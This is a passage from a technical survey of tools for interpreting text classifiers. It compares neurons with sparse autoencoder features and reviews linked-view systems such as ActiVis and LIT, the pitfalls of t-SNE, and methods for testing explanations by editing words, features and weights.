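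Shone and Dunlap (2026) report the closest test to text classification in a second report, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They used a language model's existing neurons to detect harmful text, without further training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons in a language model can therefore carry useful information about a class, but the result doesn't show that the neurons of a trained classifier are easy to label.

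### The case for sparse features

The replies so far mostly question the evidence for neurons and do not show that SAEs work better. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

Other researchers dispute whether a neuron's strongest activations are enough to explain it. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng find that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small share of a neuron's effect, and that weaker activations often come from very different inputs. Tigges and colleagues find that most of the influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of activations.

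Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as a high activation. The top 3% of 10 million tokens is 300,000 tokens, while a feature page may show only 20 examples. Those 20 could be a poor sample of the top 3%, even if the top 3% matters most.

A stronger advantage of sparse features is that they give a user fewer units to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

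The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons, almost the same number as standard BERT (12 × 3,072 = 36,864). If a BERT classifier also needed 14,000 neurons per token, a tool would have to show more than 1,100 per layer, whereas SAEfarer shows eight features. But a classifier might need far fewer neurons, because they only have to preserve its label rather than predictions for every possible next word.

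The eight features are also only an approximation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's output typically made a language model perform only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Other researchers broadly accepted the concern in their replies, though Neel Nanda noted that the conversion to computing power is difficult and guessed that SAEs could still be useful. SAEs have improved since 2024, but a short list of features can still omit information that the classifier uses. A SAEfarer user could check this by running the classifier on the SAE's rebuilt activations and counting how many labels change.

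The choice between neurons and sparse features may also depend on which activations the tool displays. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a transformer's hidden state represents more concepts than it has dimensions, but that its feed-forward neurons do not hold extra concepts in this way. SAEfarer's sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes vectors of 768 activations, the size of BERT's hidden state, rather than the 3,072 neurons in a layer. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be readable without an SAE even if the hidden state needs one.

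A news classifier would allow a direct comparison of BERT's neurons with SAE features. SAEfarer's ranking needs only an activation for each unit at each token, so it could sort both kinds of unit, and experts could judge them on the same articles by the same standard. Because BERT's neurons are almost never exactly zero, the tool would need a threshold for counting a neuron as active. Almost every neuron would be active in every article if the threshold were low, but a high threshold would hide the weak activations that make labels unreliable.

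## Linking the views

To find out whether one unit causes a group of errors, a user has to look at the misclassified texts, their words, the unit's activations and its weights. If these are in separate displays, the user must copy text and unit numbers from one to the next. Linked highlighting removes this work: when the user selects an item in one view, the tool marks the matching items in all the others.

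### Five shared keys

A tool can link two views only if both identify their contents in the same way. Five identifiers, or keys, cover most of what a text classifier produces:

| Data | Text | Token position | Layer | Unit | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | ✓ | | | | ✓ |
| Word scores | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ |
| Activations | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Weights to the classes | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The weights are the same for every text, so they have no text key, and clicking an article can't select them directly. The tool must first find the units that are active on the article and then look up their weights.

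Suppose a news classifier wrongly labels 150 technology stories "Business". In an invented tool with all four kinds of data, a user could follow these errors through the views:

1. The user clicks the matching cell of the confusion matrix, and the tool selects the 150 texts.
2. The word view fetches their word scores for "Business" and lists the words with the highest scores, such as "shares".
3. The unit view averages each unit's activation over the 150 texts. Unit 12 averages 2.0 and unit 40 averages 0.9. On all other texts, the averages are 1.9 and 0.1.
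4. The user clicks unit 40, and the tool marks the 300 texts in the dataset that activate it strongly. Of these, 60 are among the errors and 240 are not.

In step 3, sorting by the difference between the two averages puts unit 40 first. Sorting by average activation would put unit 12 first, although it is almost as active on all the other texts. Everything before step 4 came from the errors, so step 4 gives the user a comparison group. If the classifier labels the other 240 texts correctly, unit 40 can't explain the errors on its own.

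Few tools support this whole sequence. DeepNLPVis links views of the dataset, sentence and word, and TNNVis links the units within one diagram of the network.

### ActiVis at Facebook

*ActiVis* describes a system that links texts to units. Its top panel shows the classifier as a graph, with one node for each operation and one for each array of values passed between operations. Models in industry often have more than 100 nodes, so users click an array in the graph to choose which activations to open below.

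The activations form a matrix of circles, with a column for each unit and darker circles for stronger activations. A row can represent one text or the average over a subset of texts. Users can define subsets by the words in the text, the true class, the predicted class or the output score. They can also sort the columns by the values in one row.

A scatterplot beside the matrix has one dot for each text. A third panel has one square for each text, with the errors in a separate column. Pointing at a subset's row highlights its dots in the scatterplot. Pointing at a square temporarily adds that text to the matrix, and clicking keeps it there.

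The paper illustrates the links with a fictional user, Susan, who has trained a convolutional network to sort questions into six types. She sees from the squares that the network mistakes many numeric questions for requests for a description. Many of these begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?" She adds two correctly classified and two misclassified questions to the matrix and sees very different patterns. She then creates a subset of all "What is" questions, but its row shows no clear pattern. She suspects the network can't yet tell the different kinds apart, so she trains new versions that consider longer phrases.

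The links lead Susan quickly to "What is", but neither matrix comparison supports her diagnosis very well. She is looking at the last hidden layer, from which the network calculates the label directly, so questions with different labels must differ there. The subset's row also averages several types of question and, like the averages in TNNVis, can hide clear differences between them. Separate rows for numeric and descriptive "What is" questions would be a better test, and ActiVis lets users create them.

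The design came out of sessions with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook. The first version showed one text at a time, so users couldn't compare texts. The second drew a block for every operation, which overwhelmed users, so the final version separates the graph from the activations. Developers add three function calls to their training code, and Facebook's machine-learning platform provides a link to the display when training ends.

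Three employees tried ActiVis for an hour each on their own text classifiers. Two were building models to detect intentions, such as a need for transport, and had test sentences like "Let's take a cab" that a good model should recognise. They valued being able to compare these sentences with the rest of the data. One of them also used the graph to find where the model pads short texts. The third noticed that some very different texts had similar activations and that some units were never active, and decided to change the training settings. *ActiVis* does not report whether the new settings improved the model.

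### The Language Interpretability Tool

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) is an open-source program that runs in a web browser. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes ten built-in views, including a table of texts, a confusion matrix, word scores, attention weights and a scatterplot. Shared program objects store the current model, dataset and selection, and every view reads from them. Developers can therefore add a view without changing the others.

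Accuracy is useful to calculate for a group of texts, but word scores belong to one text at a time. LIT therefore has two levels of selection, described in the *UI Guide* by PAIR, the Google research group behind LIT. Clicking a cell of the confusion matrix selects all its texts, and the metrics table recalculates accuracy for them. The word-score view displays one text from the group, called the primary selection, and arrow buttons move through the rest. Users can also save a group under a name for later.

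Linking views by token position can match the wrong text, because position 7 may be a whole word in one view and part of a word in another. In LIT, the developer declares which list of tokens each set of gradients or attention weights belongs to.

Tenney and colleagues demonstrate the links with a BERT sentiment classifier. They searched for "not" and found 56 sentences, and the metrics table showed that the model had labelled all of them correctly. For one sentence, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the word scores marked "not" and "ultimate" as important. The perfect result does not rule out errors on such sentences, because a model with a true error rate of 5% would still label all 56 correctly about 6% of the time.

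None of the ten views shows single units or weights. A user can go from a group of errors to their words, but not to a unit that the errors share. ActiVis, by contrast, shows units but no word scores.

LIT has since expanded beyond text classifiers. According to PAIR's *Releases*, version 0.5 renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool because it now also handled images and tables. Version 1.1 added word scores for the prompts of language models, and later releases mostly extended this work. Development has since slowed. Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024) dates the latest version to 20 December 2024, and no newer one had appeared by November 2026. The quick-start example is still a small BERT sentiment classifier, so LIT remains usable for its original purpose.

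### Scatterplots and false clusters

Both tools have a scatterplot that places texts with similar activations close together. Each text starts as a list of perhaps 768 activations, which the tool reduces to two or three coordinates. The common methods are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP.

PCA keeps the directions along which the texts vary most. Because it is a plain projection, any two texts are at least as far apart in the full list of activations as they are in the plot. Texts that overlap in the plot may still be far apart in a direction that it leaves out.

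t-SNE tries to preserve neighbours instead. It first converts distances into shares. If **x**ᵢ holds the activations for text *i*, the share of text *j* among the neighbours of *i* is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = *e*^(−|**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ|² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) / (sum of *e*^(−|**x**ᵢ − **x**ₖ|² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) over all other texts *k*)

The method sets *σ*ᵢ so that every text has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then moves the dots around the plane until their distances give similar shares.

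Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point out a serious weakness in this formula. Adding a constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, *e*^(−*C*/2*σ*ᵢ²), so the shares don't change. For example, suppose a text has one neighbour in its own group at a distance of 1 and one in another group at a distance of 3:

| | Original | After adding 100 to each squared distance |
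|---|---|---|
| Distance to own group | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance to other group | 3 | 10.44 |
| Neighbour shares (2*σ*² = 4) | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The silhouette score measures how well a text fits its group. It is the distance to the nearest other group minus the distance to the text's own group, divided by the larger of the two. The score falls from 0.67 to 0.04 in the table, but t-SNE receives the same shares in both cases and can produce the same plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no separation between the groups.

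They also show that t-SNE can hide real clusters. Adding one point between two high-dimensional clusters made the clusters disappear from the plot. t-SNE also often places distant outliers inside an ordinary cluster, so the plot is not a reliable way to find them.

The proofs show what can happen, but not how often. The exact construction for *n* texts needs *n* − 1 dimensions, so it wouldn't work for 10,000 texts with 768 activations each. It also preserves the order of each text's neighbours, so a t-SNE plot can be a reasonable way to find similar texts even when the gaps between its clusters mean nothing.

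UMAP has similar problems. *DRtool* (2025) warns that t-SNE and UMAP often show clusters where none exist, and that the clusters' sizes and positions can be unreliable. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters anyway. Researchers also often use PCA to look for clusters, although t-SNE and UMAP are better suited to that task.

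This affects one of the claims in *ActiVis*. Its t-SNE plots show the question types becoming more clustered from one layer to the next, and *ActiVis* interprets this as a change in the activations. That is plausible in a trained classifier, but the plots can't establish it. Silhouette scores calculated from each layer's full activations would be better evidence.

### Drawing the decision boundary with EBBE-Text

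A scatterplot also gives a poor idea of how close a text is to receiving a different label. Delaforge, Azé and colleagues (2022), in *EBBE-Text*, built a tool for two-class models that shows this distance exactly. If the last layer multiplies a text's activations **z** by weights **β** and chooses a class by the sign of the result, the texts with a result of zero form a flat boundary. The distance to it (leaving out the bias) is

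distance = (**β** · **z**) / |**β**|

For **z** = (2, 1) and **β** = (3, 4), the dot product is 10 and the length of **β** is 5, so the distance from **z** to the boundary is 2. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.8, −0.6).

EBBE-Text draws the decision boundary as a vertical line and places each text to its left or right according to the predicted class. The colour shows the true class, so errors stand out. Each text's horizontal distance from the line is exact, but it is only the logit divided by a constant, so a plot of logits would put the texts in the same order. The vertical positions come from an approximate layout that keeps similar texts close together, so vertical gaps have no precise meaning.

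The tool's main addition is to divide the dataset into "localities", groups of similar texts. It uses the first stage of UMAP to connect each text to its nearest neighbours, then cuts connections until each group is small enough. Because UMAP's first stage works on the full activations, the grouping avoids the distortions of a two-dimensional plot, though it also depends partly on the size limits.

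Within a locality, pointing at a common word marks every text that contains it, both at the boundary and in the scatterplots. Selecting a text shows its neighbours and a path through similar texts to the boundary.

Delaforge and colleagues used these links on a recurrent classifier of Amazon reviews. They selected a review that was labelled positive but that the model had classified as negative, and the text did sound negative. About half of the apparent errors near that review had wrong labels or were hard even for people to classify. A confusion matrix would have counted all of them as model errors.

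In another case, a GPT-2 classifier tested on 8,972 news headlines wrongly labelled 702 real ones as fake but only two fake ones as real. Its errors lay at most about 4 units from the boundary, while groups without errors rarely came closer than 6 units. Delaforge and colleagues concluded that the boundary should move towards the fake side. This is sensible, but a developer should choose the new position using data other than the test headlines.

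### What to compute in advance

Linked views feel like a single tool only if they respond quickly, so the software has to calculate much of its data before the user opens it. Storage limits how much it can calculate in advance. The table assumes 100,000 texts of 50 tokens, a standard BERT model and 2 bytes per number.

| Stored data | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, one layer | 5,000,000 tokens × 768 × 2 bytes | 7.7 GB |
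| Hidden states, all 12 layers | 7.7 GB × 12 | 92 GB |
| Feed-forward neurons, one layer | 5,000,000 × 3,072 × 2 bytes | 31 GB |
| Attention weights, all 144 heads | 100,000 × 144 × 50 × 50 × 2 bytes | 72 GB |
| Marker token only, one layer | 100,000 × 768 × 2 bytes | 0.15 GB |
| Eight sparse features per token | 5,000,000 × 8 × 4 bytes | 0.16 GB |

Each sparse feature needs 4 bytes because the tool must store the feature's index as well as its activation. The sparse features still take up only about a fiftieth as much space as the hidden states they replace.

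The order of the data on disk also affects search speed. The activations of one text in one layer take up 77 kilobytes, and all those of one unit take up 10 megabytes. If the file stores the data text by text, finding the texts that activate unit 40 requires searching all 7.7 GB. A second copy ordered by unit, or a short list of the top texts for each unit, makes this search fast.

ActiVis saves space by storing only the layers that the developer names, usually a few near the output. By default, it shows a sample of about 1,000 texts, and users can add their own test cases. It averages the activations of the texts in each subset by multiplying a table of subset membership by the table of activations and dividing by the size of each subset. For example, a subset of two texts with activations of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0) has the row (0.3, 0.4). The computation time grows in proportion to the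 number of texts, and the system's developers tested ActiVis on a dataset of 5 million. Defining a new subset was slower because ActiVis had to load the dataset into memory to find the matching texts.

LIT calculates predictions for the whole dataset when it opens and keeps them for reuse. It could handle about 10,000 texts in 2020, while PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* now gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000, depending on the computers used. Drawing can be the bottleneck, since the scatterplot may become slow on older machines when it shows more than a few thousand points.

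Some calculations are too slow to run before the user asks for them. If a classifier processes 200 texts per second, LIME takes 15 seconds to explain one text using 3,000 altered versions of it, and more than 17 days to explain 100,000 texts. LIT therefore has a switch that stops it from computing slow word scores at every click. LIT must also run the model on any text the user adds or edits, so it keeps the model in memory.

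EBBE-Text needs the most preparation. Delaforge and colleagues tested it with three models, and preparing 10,000 texts took about 1.7 to 4.3 hours, depending on the model. Most of that time was spent arranging the points along the boundary. They advise against using it with more than 100,000 texts.

### When the model's internals are hidden

Many of these views are impossible if a company provides the classifier only through an interface that accepts a text and returns an answer. *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning* (Wang, Liu and Zhang, 2023), a survey of 143 papers, found that nearly all the tools used a model's inputs and outputs, but only some used the values in between. Tools that need those values work only with particular kinds of model.

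According to PAIR's *Components and Features*, LIT can connect to a model on a remote server and show every view for which the server returns the data. A team that controls its own server can have it return gradients and activations, but a company selling access to its model may return only class scores or a label.

| View | With class scores | With the label only |
|---|---|---|
| Table of texts, confusion matrix, accuracy by subset | Yes | Yes |
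| Texts arranged by class score | Yes | No |
| Deletion scores and LIME | Yes | Only whether the label changes |
| Gradient scores and attention weights | No | No |
| Scatterplot of hidden states | No | No |
| Units, sparse features and weights | No | No |

With two classes, the user can calculate the difference between the logits from a probability *p* as log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.88 gives a difference of about 2. This difference is enough to reproduce EBBE-Text's horizontal axis up to a constant, but not its groups of similar texts. The user could group the texts with a separate open model, but the groups would reflect how that model arranges the texts rather than how the classifier does.

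If the interface returns only a label but varies its answers at random, the user can estimate a label's probability by repeating the request and counting how often the label appears. With 100 answers, the estimate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Doing this for each of 3,000 altered texts in LIME would require 300,000 requests to colour the words of a single text. Stored answers require fewer requests, but they limit the user to texts that the model has already labelled. PAIR notes that LIT can't edit texts or calculate LIME scores when it has only stored predictions, because both require new answers from the model.

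## Testing an explanation by editing words, features and weights

A display shows which values occur together, but not which of them produced the label. If a unit is active on most of the technology stories that a classifier labels "Business", the unit may cause the errors, or something else in those stories, such as a company name, may cause both the activation and the errors. The rankings that Kerrigan and colleagues built into SAEfarer do not distinguish between these possibilities. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states the usual remedy, which is to change the feature and measure how the output changes.

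### Three edits with the same result

In the invented two-filter classifier, a user may suspect that filter B makes "not good film" negative. Three different edits can test this:

| Edit | Filter A | Filter B | Output weight of B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Replace *not* with *very* | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Set filter B to zero | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Set the output weight of B to zero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

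All three edits raise the probability of "positive" from 0.27 to 0.73, but they support different conclusions. Replacing *not* with *very* shows that the label depends on which of the two words is in this sentence. It doesn't show which filter is responsible, because a new word can affect every filter.

Setting B to zero shows that this text gets a negative label only because B is active, but it doesn't show which word activated B. To connect the word with the filter, the user can combine the two edits by replacing *not* with *very* while holding B at 1. The logit stays at −1, so the word's whole effect passes through B.

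Setting the weight to zero changes the classifier itself, so it affects every text. Such an edit can repair a classifier, but this one would make it worse, because it would then label every "not good" review positive.

Setting B to zero on every text would have the same effect as removing its weight, because B has only one outgoing connection. In a deeper network, a unit usually feeds several others, so ablating it tests the combined effect of all its outgoing connections, while removing one weight tests only one of them. Suppose B fed two later units, D and E, which each copied its activation, and the logit were A − 3D + E. The logit for "not good film" would still be 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, and setting B to zero would still raise it to 1. But cutting the connection from B to D would raise the logit to 2, and cutting the one from B to E would lower it to −2.

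### Editing pairs of sentences

*Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which users can edit both the text and the model's internals. *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019) added a way to edit the prediction. The main task is to classify whether the first of two sentences implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The model encodes the words, uses attention weights to match words across the two sentences, and then classifies the result.

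In one case, the model wrongly predicted that "A woman in a green jacket is drinking tea" implies "A woman is drinking green tea". The attention display showed a strong match between the two occurrences of "green", although they describe different things. When the researchers set this match to zero, the label changed to neutral, which is correct.

The result suggests that the match contributed to the error, but the edit also changed other weights because NLIZE rescales each edited row of attention weights to add up to 1. If "green" had weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three words, setting the first to zero would raise the others to 0.67 and 0.33. These stronger matches may account for part of the correction.

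Another pair described a child making a snowball in a large pile of snow. Replacing "pile" with "heap" in the second sentence changed the label from entailment to neutral, and the attention display showed a poor match between the two words. Strengthening the match by hand moved the prediction only to the boundary between neutral and entailment, so the poor match explains at most part of the error. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from how the model encodes the words.

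NLIZE can also automatically replace nouns and verbs with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. It calculates the stability of a prediction as the share of altered sentence pairs that keep the predicted label. Across about 10,000 pairs, correct entailment predictions were much less stable than correct predictions of the other two classes. The model may be right to change the label in these cases, because entailment fails if the second sentence becomes more specific than the first, and a near-synonym can be slightly more specific than the original word.

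Finally, the user can drag a wrong prediction to the correct label. NLIZE then looks for new weights that minimise

*C* × (error on this pair) + (size of the change in the weights)

The user can let the encoder, the attention stage, the classifier or any combination of them change, which gives seven options. In a test on a single pair, every option produced the correct label except changing the attention stage alone. The experts concluded that predictions depend mainly on how the encoder and the classifier represent meaning. One pair is weak evidence for this, and the outcome also depends on *C*, which sets how large a change the tool allows.

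### Editing many texts automatically

Hand edits can't show how often a classifier relies on a pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the process for BERT and RoBERTa, a related encoder. A language model proposes patterns and writes each one as a short test that a computer can run, such as checking whether the second sentence contains a negation. UNMASK keeps the patterns strongly associated with a label in the training data. A language model then rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing the correct label.

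If *p* is the classifier's probability for the associated label, the effect of one edit is

Δ*p* = *p*(edited text) − *p*(original text)

A pattern counts as used if the average Δ*p* is below −0.03 and the drop is statistically significant. On sentence pairs, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. The pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second multiplied the odds of the associated label by ten in the data. A tool that ranked patterns by correlation would have put it near the top, but neither model used it.

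The same test didn't detect BERT sentiment classifiers using any of the five candidate patterns for SST-2 or the eight for IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are legitimate evidence for the label. However, the edits had to preserve the sentiment. A model that relies on "awful" would still label a review negative if the edit replaced the word with "dreadful", so the result doesn't show that the classifiers ignore these words.

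### Switching off filters with FIND

The word clouds in FIND can also guide repairs. The user decides from them which filters to switch off, and the new class probabilities are

**p** = softmax((**W** ⊙ **Q**)**f** + **b**)

Here **f** holds the filters' pooled values, **W** the weights to the classes and **b** the biases. **Q** is a table of ones with a column of zeros for each disabled filter, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. FIND then retrains the final layer on the original training data and leaves the filters unchanged.

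Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues again used convolutional classifiers with 30 filters and had ten crowdworkers judge each word cloud. FIND disabled a filter if the majority did not choose the class that its weights supported. The table shows averages over three models.

| Training data | Task | Training texts | Filters disabled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosbias | surgeon or nurse | 3,832 | 11.3 | Gender gap fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives |
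| Waseem | abusive or not | 10,144 | 12 | Gender gap rose |
| 20 Newsgroups | Christianity or atheism | 863 | 14.3 | Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on similar texts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages |
| Amazon clothing reviews | positive or negative | 3,000 | 6 | Average macro F1 rose modestly on three other sets of reviews |

The gender gap is the sum of the absolute differences between each gender's error rate and the overall error rate. In the newsgroup models, many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as "Keith" and "Schneider", which are useless for classifying text from other websites. In the clothing models, one disabled filter responded to "my … year old", a phrase common in positive reviews of children's clothes.

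The workers kept filters for phrases such as "she supervises nursing students" because these phrases indicated an occupation as well as a gender. One annotator therefore disabled every filter whose main phrases contained a gendered word. For the biographies, this removed 12 filters on average and reduced the gaps further, while macro F1 fell only from 0.950 to 0.933.

The increase in bias on the Waseem data has a similar cause. Many filters responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers kept them as evidence of abuse. With 12 other filters disabled, the classifier may have relied more heavily on these. Disabling all filters with gendered words, 18 on average, reduced the gaps on this dataset but lowered macro F1 by about 4%.

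Because FIND retrains the final layer, these figures don't isolate the effect of disabling filters. Retraining the layer with all 30 filters active, or with as many disabled at random as the workers disabled, would show how much the workers' choices contributed.

### Removing sparse features

If a filter mixes gender with occupation, the user can't remove one without the other. Sparse features may separate them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tested this on a classifier that used the activations of the small language model Pythia-70M. The training biographies were all of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier was only 61.9% accurate, and it labelled men as professors and women as nurses 87.4% of the time.

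The researchers identified 67 sparse features that influenced the classifier, read their activating examples and judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession. Setting those 55 to zero raised accuracy to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to chance. They needed no labels from the balanced set to choose the features.

They could not repeat the procedure with neurons because hardly any were interpretable. Instead, they used the balanced set to select the 55 neurons most responsible for the gender signal. Ablating these raised accuracy to only 75.5%. But removing 55 neurons may be a much smaller edit than removing 55 sparse features. In another task, fewer than 100 features explained most of a model's behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

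In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on larger models. They chose candidate features with a sparse regression, which predicts the profession from as few features as possible, then picked out the gender-related ones by hand. The table shows accuracy on the balanced set.

| Language model | Original classifier | Features set to zero | Features set to zero, classifier retrained | Classifier trained on balanced data | Gap closed without retraining |
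|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 61.9% | 90.5% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.6% | 77.5% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 31% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.8% | 81.5% | 96.9% | 95.7% | 43% |

The last column uses a score from *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024):

(accuracy after ablation − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

Researchers now also use this kind of test to compare sparse autoencoders, as in *Aligned Training* (2026).

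On both Gemma models, the ablation reduced the gender signal almost to chance, which supports the diagnosis that the original classifiers relied on gender. But most of the gain in accuracy came from retraining. The original classifiers may have learned little about professions, or the ablation may have shifted the logits and left the boundary between the classes in the wrong place. Either way, the 95.1% accuracy is that of a retrained classifier, so it can't confirm an explanation of the original one. Small differences also mean little here, since two of the repaired classifiers beat the ones trained on balanced data, whose performance should be an upper limit.

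These experiments remove dozens of features at once. In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) found with seven classifiers and four datasets that a single feature often has little effect. They measured how often removing one feature changes the label of a text on which the feature is active. An average over all texts would make rare features look unimportant. If a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 texts and removing it changes the label of 50, its rate is 50% by their measure but 0.5% over the whole dataset.

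Removing a feature from BERT changed 2.0% of the labels on average with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and 9.9% with ClassifSAE, the paper's own version, which trains the autoencoder together with a small classifier that copies the model's labels. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the rates were 16.0% and 17.6%. The low figure for BERT calls for caution with tools such as SAEfarer, because replacing BERT's hidden state with the ordinary autoencoder's copy, built from 20 features, changed 2.6% of the labels, slightly more than removing a typical feature did.

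A rival method, HI-Concept, reached 29.7% on BERT because its training rewards features that change the output. However, its features were active on 39% of texts, compared with 10% for ClassifSAE, and the texts that activated each feature had less in common. Features with a strong effect on the label are therefore not always the easiest to understand.

Testing thousands of features one at a time is slow, but a gradient can predict the results:

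predicted change = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

For filter B, this gives −2 × (0 − 1) = 2, which is exact because the logit is a weighted sum of the filters. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports that one backward pass also gives close predictions for sparse features in a language model. A tool could rank the features by these estimates and actually ablate only the top ones. Like gradient word scores, the estimates can miss a unit that switches on or off partway through the edit.

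### Unnatural texts and activations

In the invented classifier, *very* has an embedding of zeros, so replacing *not* with *very* only removes the effect of *not*. In a trained model, *very* may raise the logit for "positive" by itself, so the edit combines the effect of removing *not* with the effect of adding *very*. Trying several replacements would help to separate the two effects.

Automatic replacements can also produce strange sentences. Liu and colleagues found that WordNet often suggests rare words or obscure uses, so they added paraphrases made by translating a sentence into another language and back with Google's translation service. These paraphrases read more naturally but can change several words at once.

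Even careful rewriting can change a text's correct label. Of 100 checked edits that UNMASK had accepted, 94 preserved the label. In the worst case, the other six could lower the average probability by 0.06, twice the minimum effect that Ravuru and Srivastava require. An error of that size matters little for a strong effect but could create a weak one. Some edits also removed several patterns together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each pattern's effect.

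Edits inside the model have a similar problem, because zero is not always a neutral activation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, compare pairs of statements that differ in one fact, so that one is true and the other false. If a unit's activation is *a* on the first text and *a*′ on its partner, with a midpoint of *m*, the "dose" of a new value *v* is

dose = 2(*v* − *m*) / (*a* − *a*′)

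A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference in activation between the two texts, and −1 gives the unit the activation it has on the partner text.

Setting filter B to zero in "not good film" is a dose of −1, because B is 1 for this text and 0 for "very good film", so the edit uses a value that B often takes. But a unit with activations of 5 and 3 on two texts has a midpoint of 4, so setting it to zero is a dose of 2 × (0 − 4) / (5 − 3) = −4. This removes the evidence for the first label, but it also pushes the unit far past its activation on the other text, to a value that the unit may never have taken.

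Setting the unit to its average activation is safer but can still change the activation too much. If the average is 4 and the activations on two similar texts are 4.6 and 4.4, the dose is 2 × (4 − 4.5) / 0.2 = −5. Copying the activation from a matching text with the other label avoids this problem.

### Units that offset each other

An important unit can appear unimportant if other units offset its removal. Suppose unit P adds 3 to the logit but also activates unit R, which subtracts 2. Setting P to zero also switches R off, so the logit falls by only 1, which is P's total effect. If the user holds R at its original activation during the edit, the logit falls by 3, which is P's direct effect. A tool could usefully show both.

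Ahmad and colleagues found many units like R in four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the dose to these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units, including single neurons and combinations of weights. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, 52 of them in the opposite direction.

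These 52 units were already counteracting the main neurons in the unedited model. The ablation removed what they were responding to, rather than switching them on to repair the damage. The proportion may be lower elsewhere, because the researchers selected units whose weights matched words for "true" or "false".

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backup components by removing the main ones, then testing the others, some of which become important only after the removal. This compensation may be a particular concern in fine-tuned classifiers. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that compensation increased during fine-tuning, although this result is for one attention head in a name-completion task.

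### Repairs that fit a few examples

Correcting one text shows only that some change to the model can produce the right label. When a user drags a prediction to the correct class in NLIZE, the tool keeps the change in the weights small, but even a small change can affect many other texts, which share those weights. A developer therefore needs to count the labels a repair makes wrong as well as those it corrects. That count is also missing for the repair of "dvd" in DeepNLPVis.

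The choice of test data matters just as much. The newsgroup repair in FIND would look harmful on texts from the original source and helpful on web pages. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues also adopted the stricter rule for gendered words after seeing the results of the first rule, so a fairer test of the stricter rule would use texts that were not involved in that decision.

A repair that works on one task may fail on another. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only the final layer of BERT on data in which each pattern was equally common in every class. For toxic comments, this raised accuracy on the group of texts classified least accurately from 59.0% to 71.8%. For sentence pairs, the same method lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and did not make the classifier more robust. They suggest that the patterns in sentence pairs are spread across three classes in a way that new weights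 in the final layer can't correct.

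## Whether the tools help the people who use them

Repairing a classifier shows whether a diagnosis was useful, but someone first has to open the tool, learn to operate it and interpret its output correctly. Success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next, since people can like a display and still misunderstand the model.

### What developers ask for

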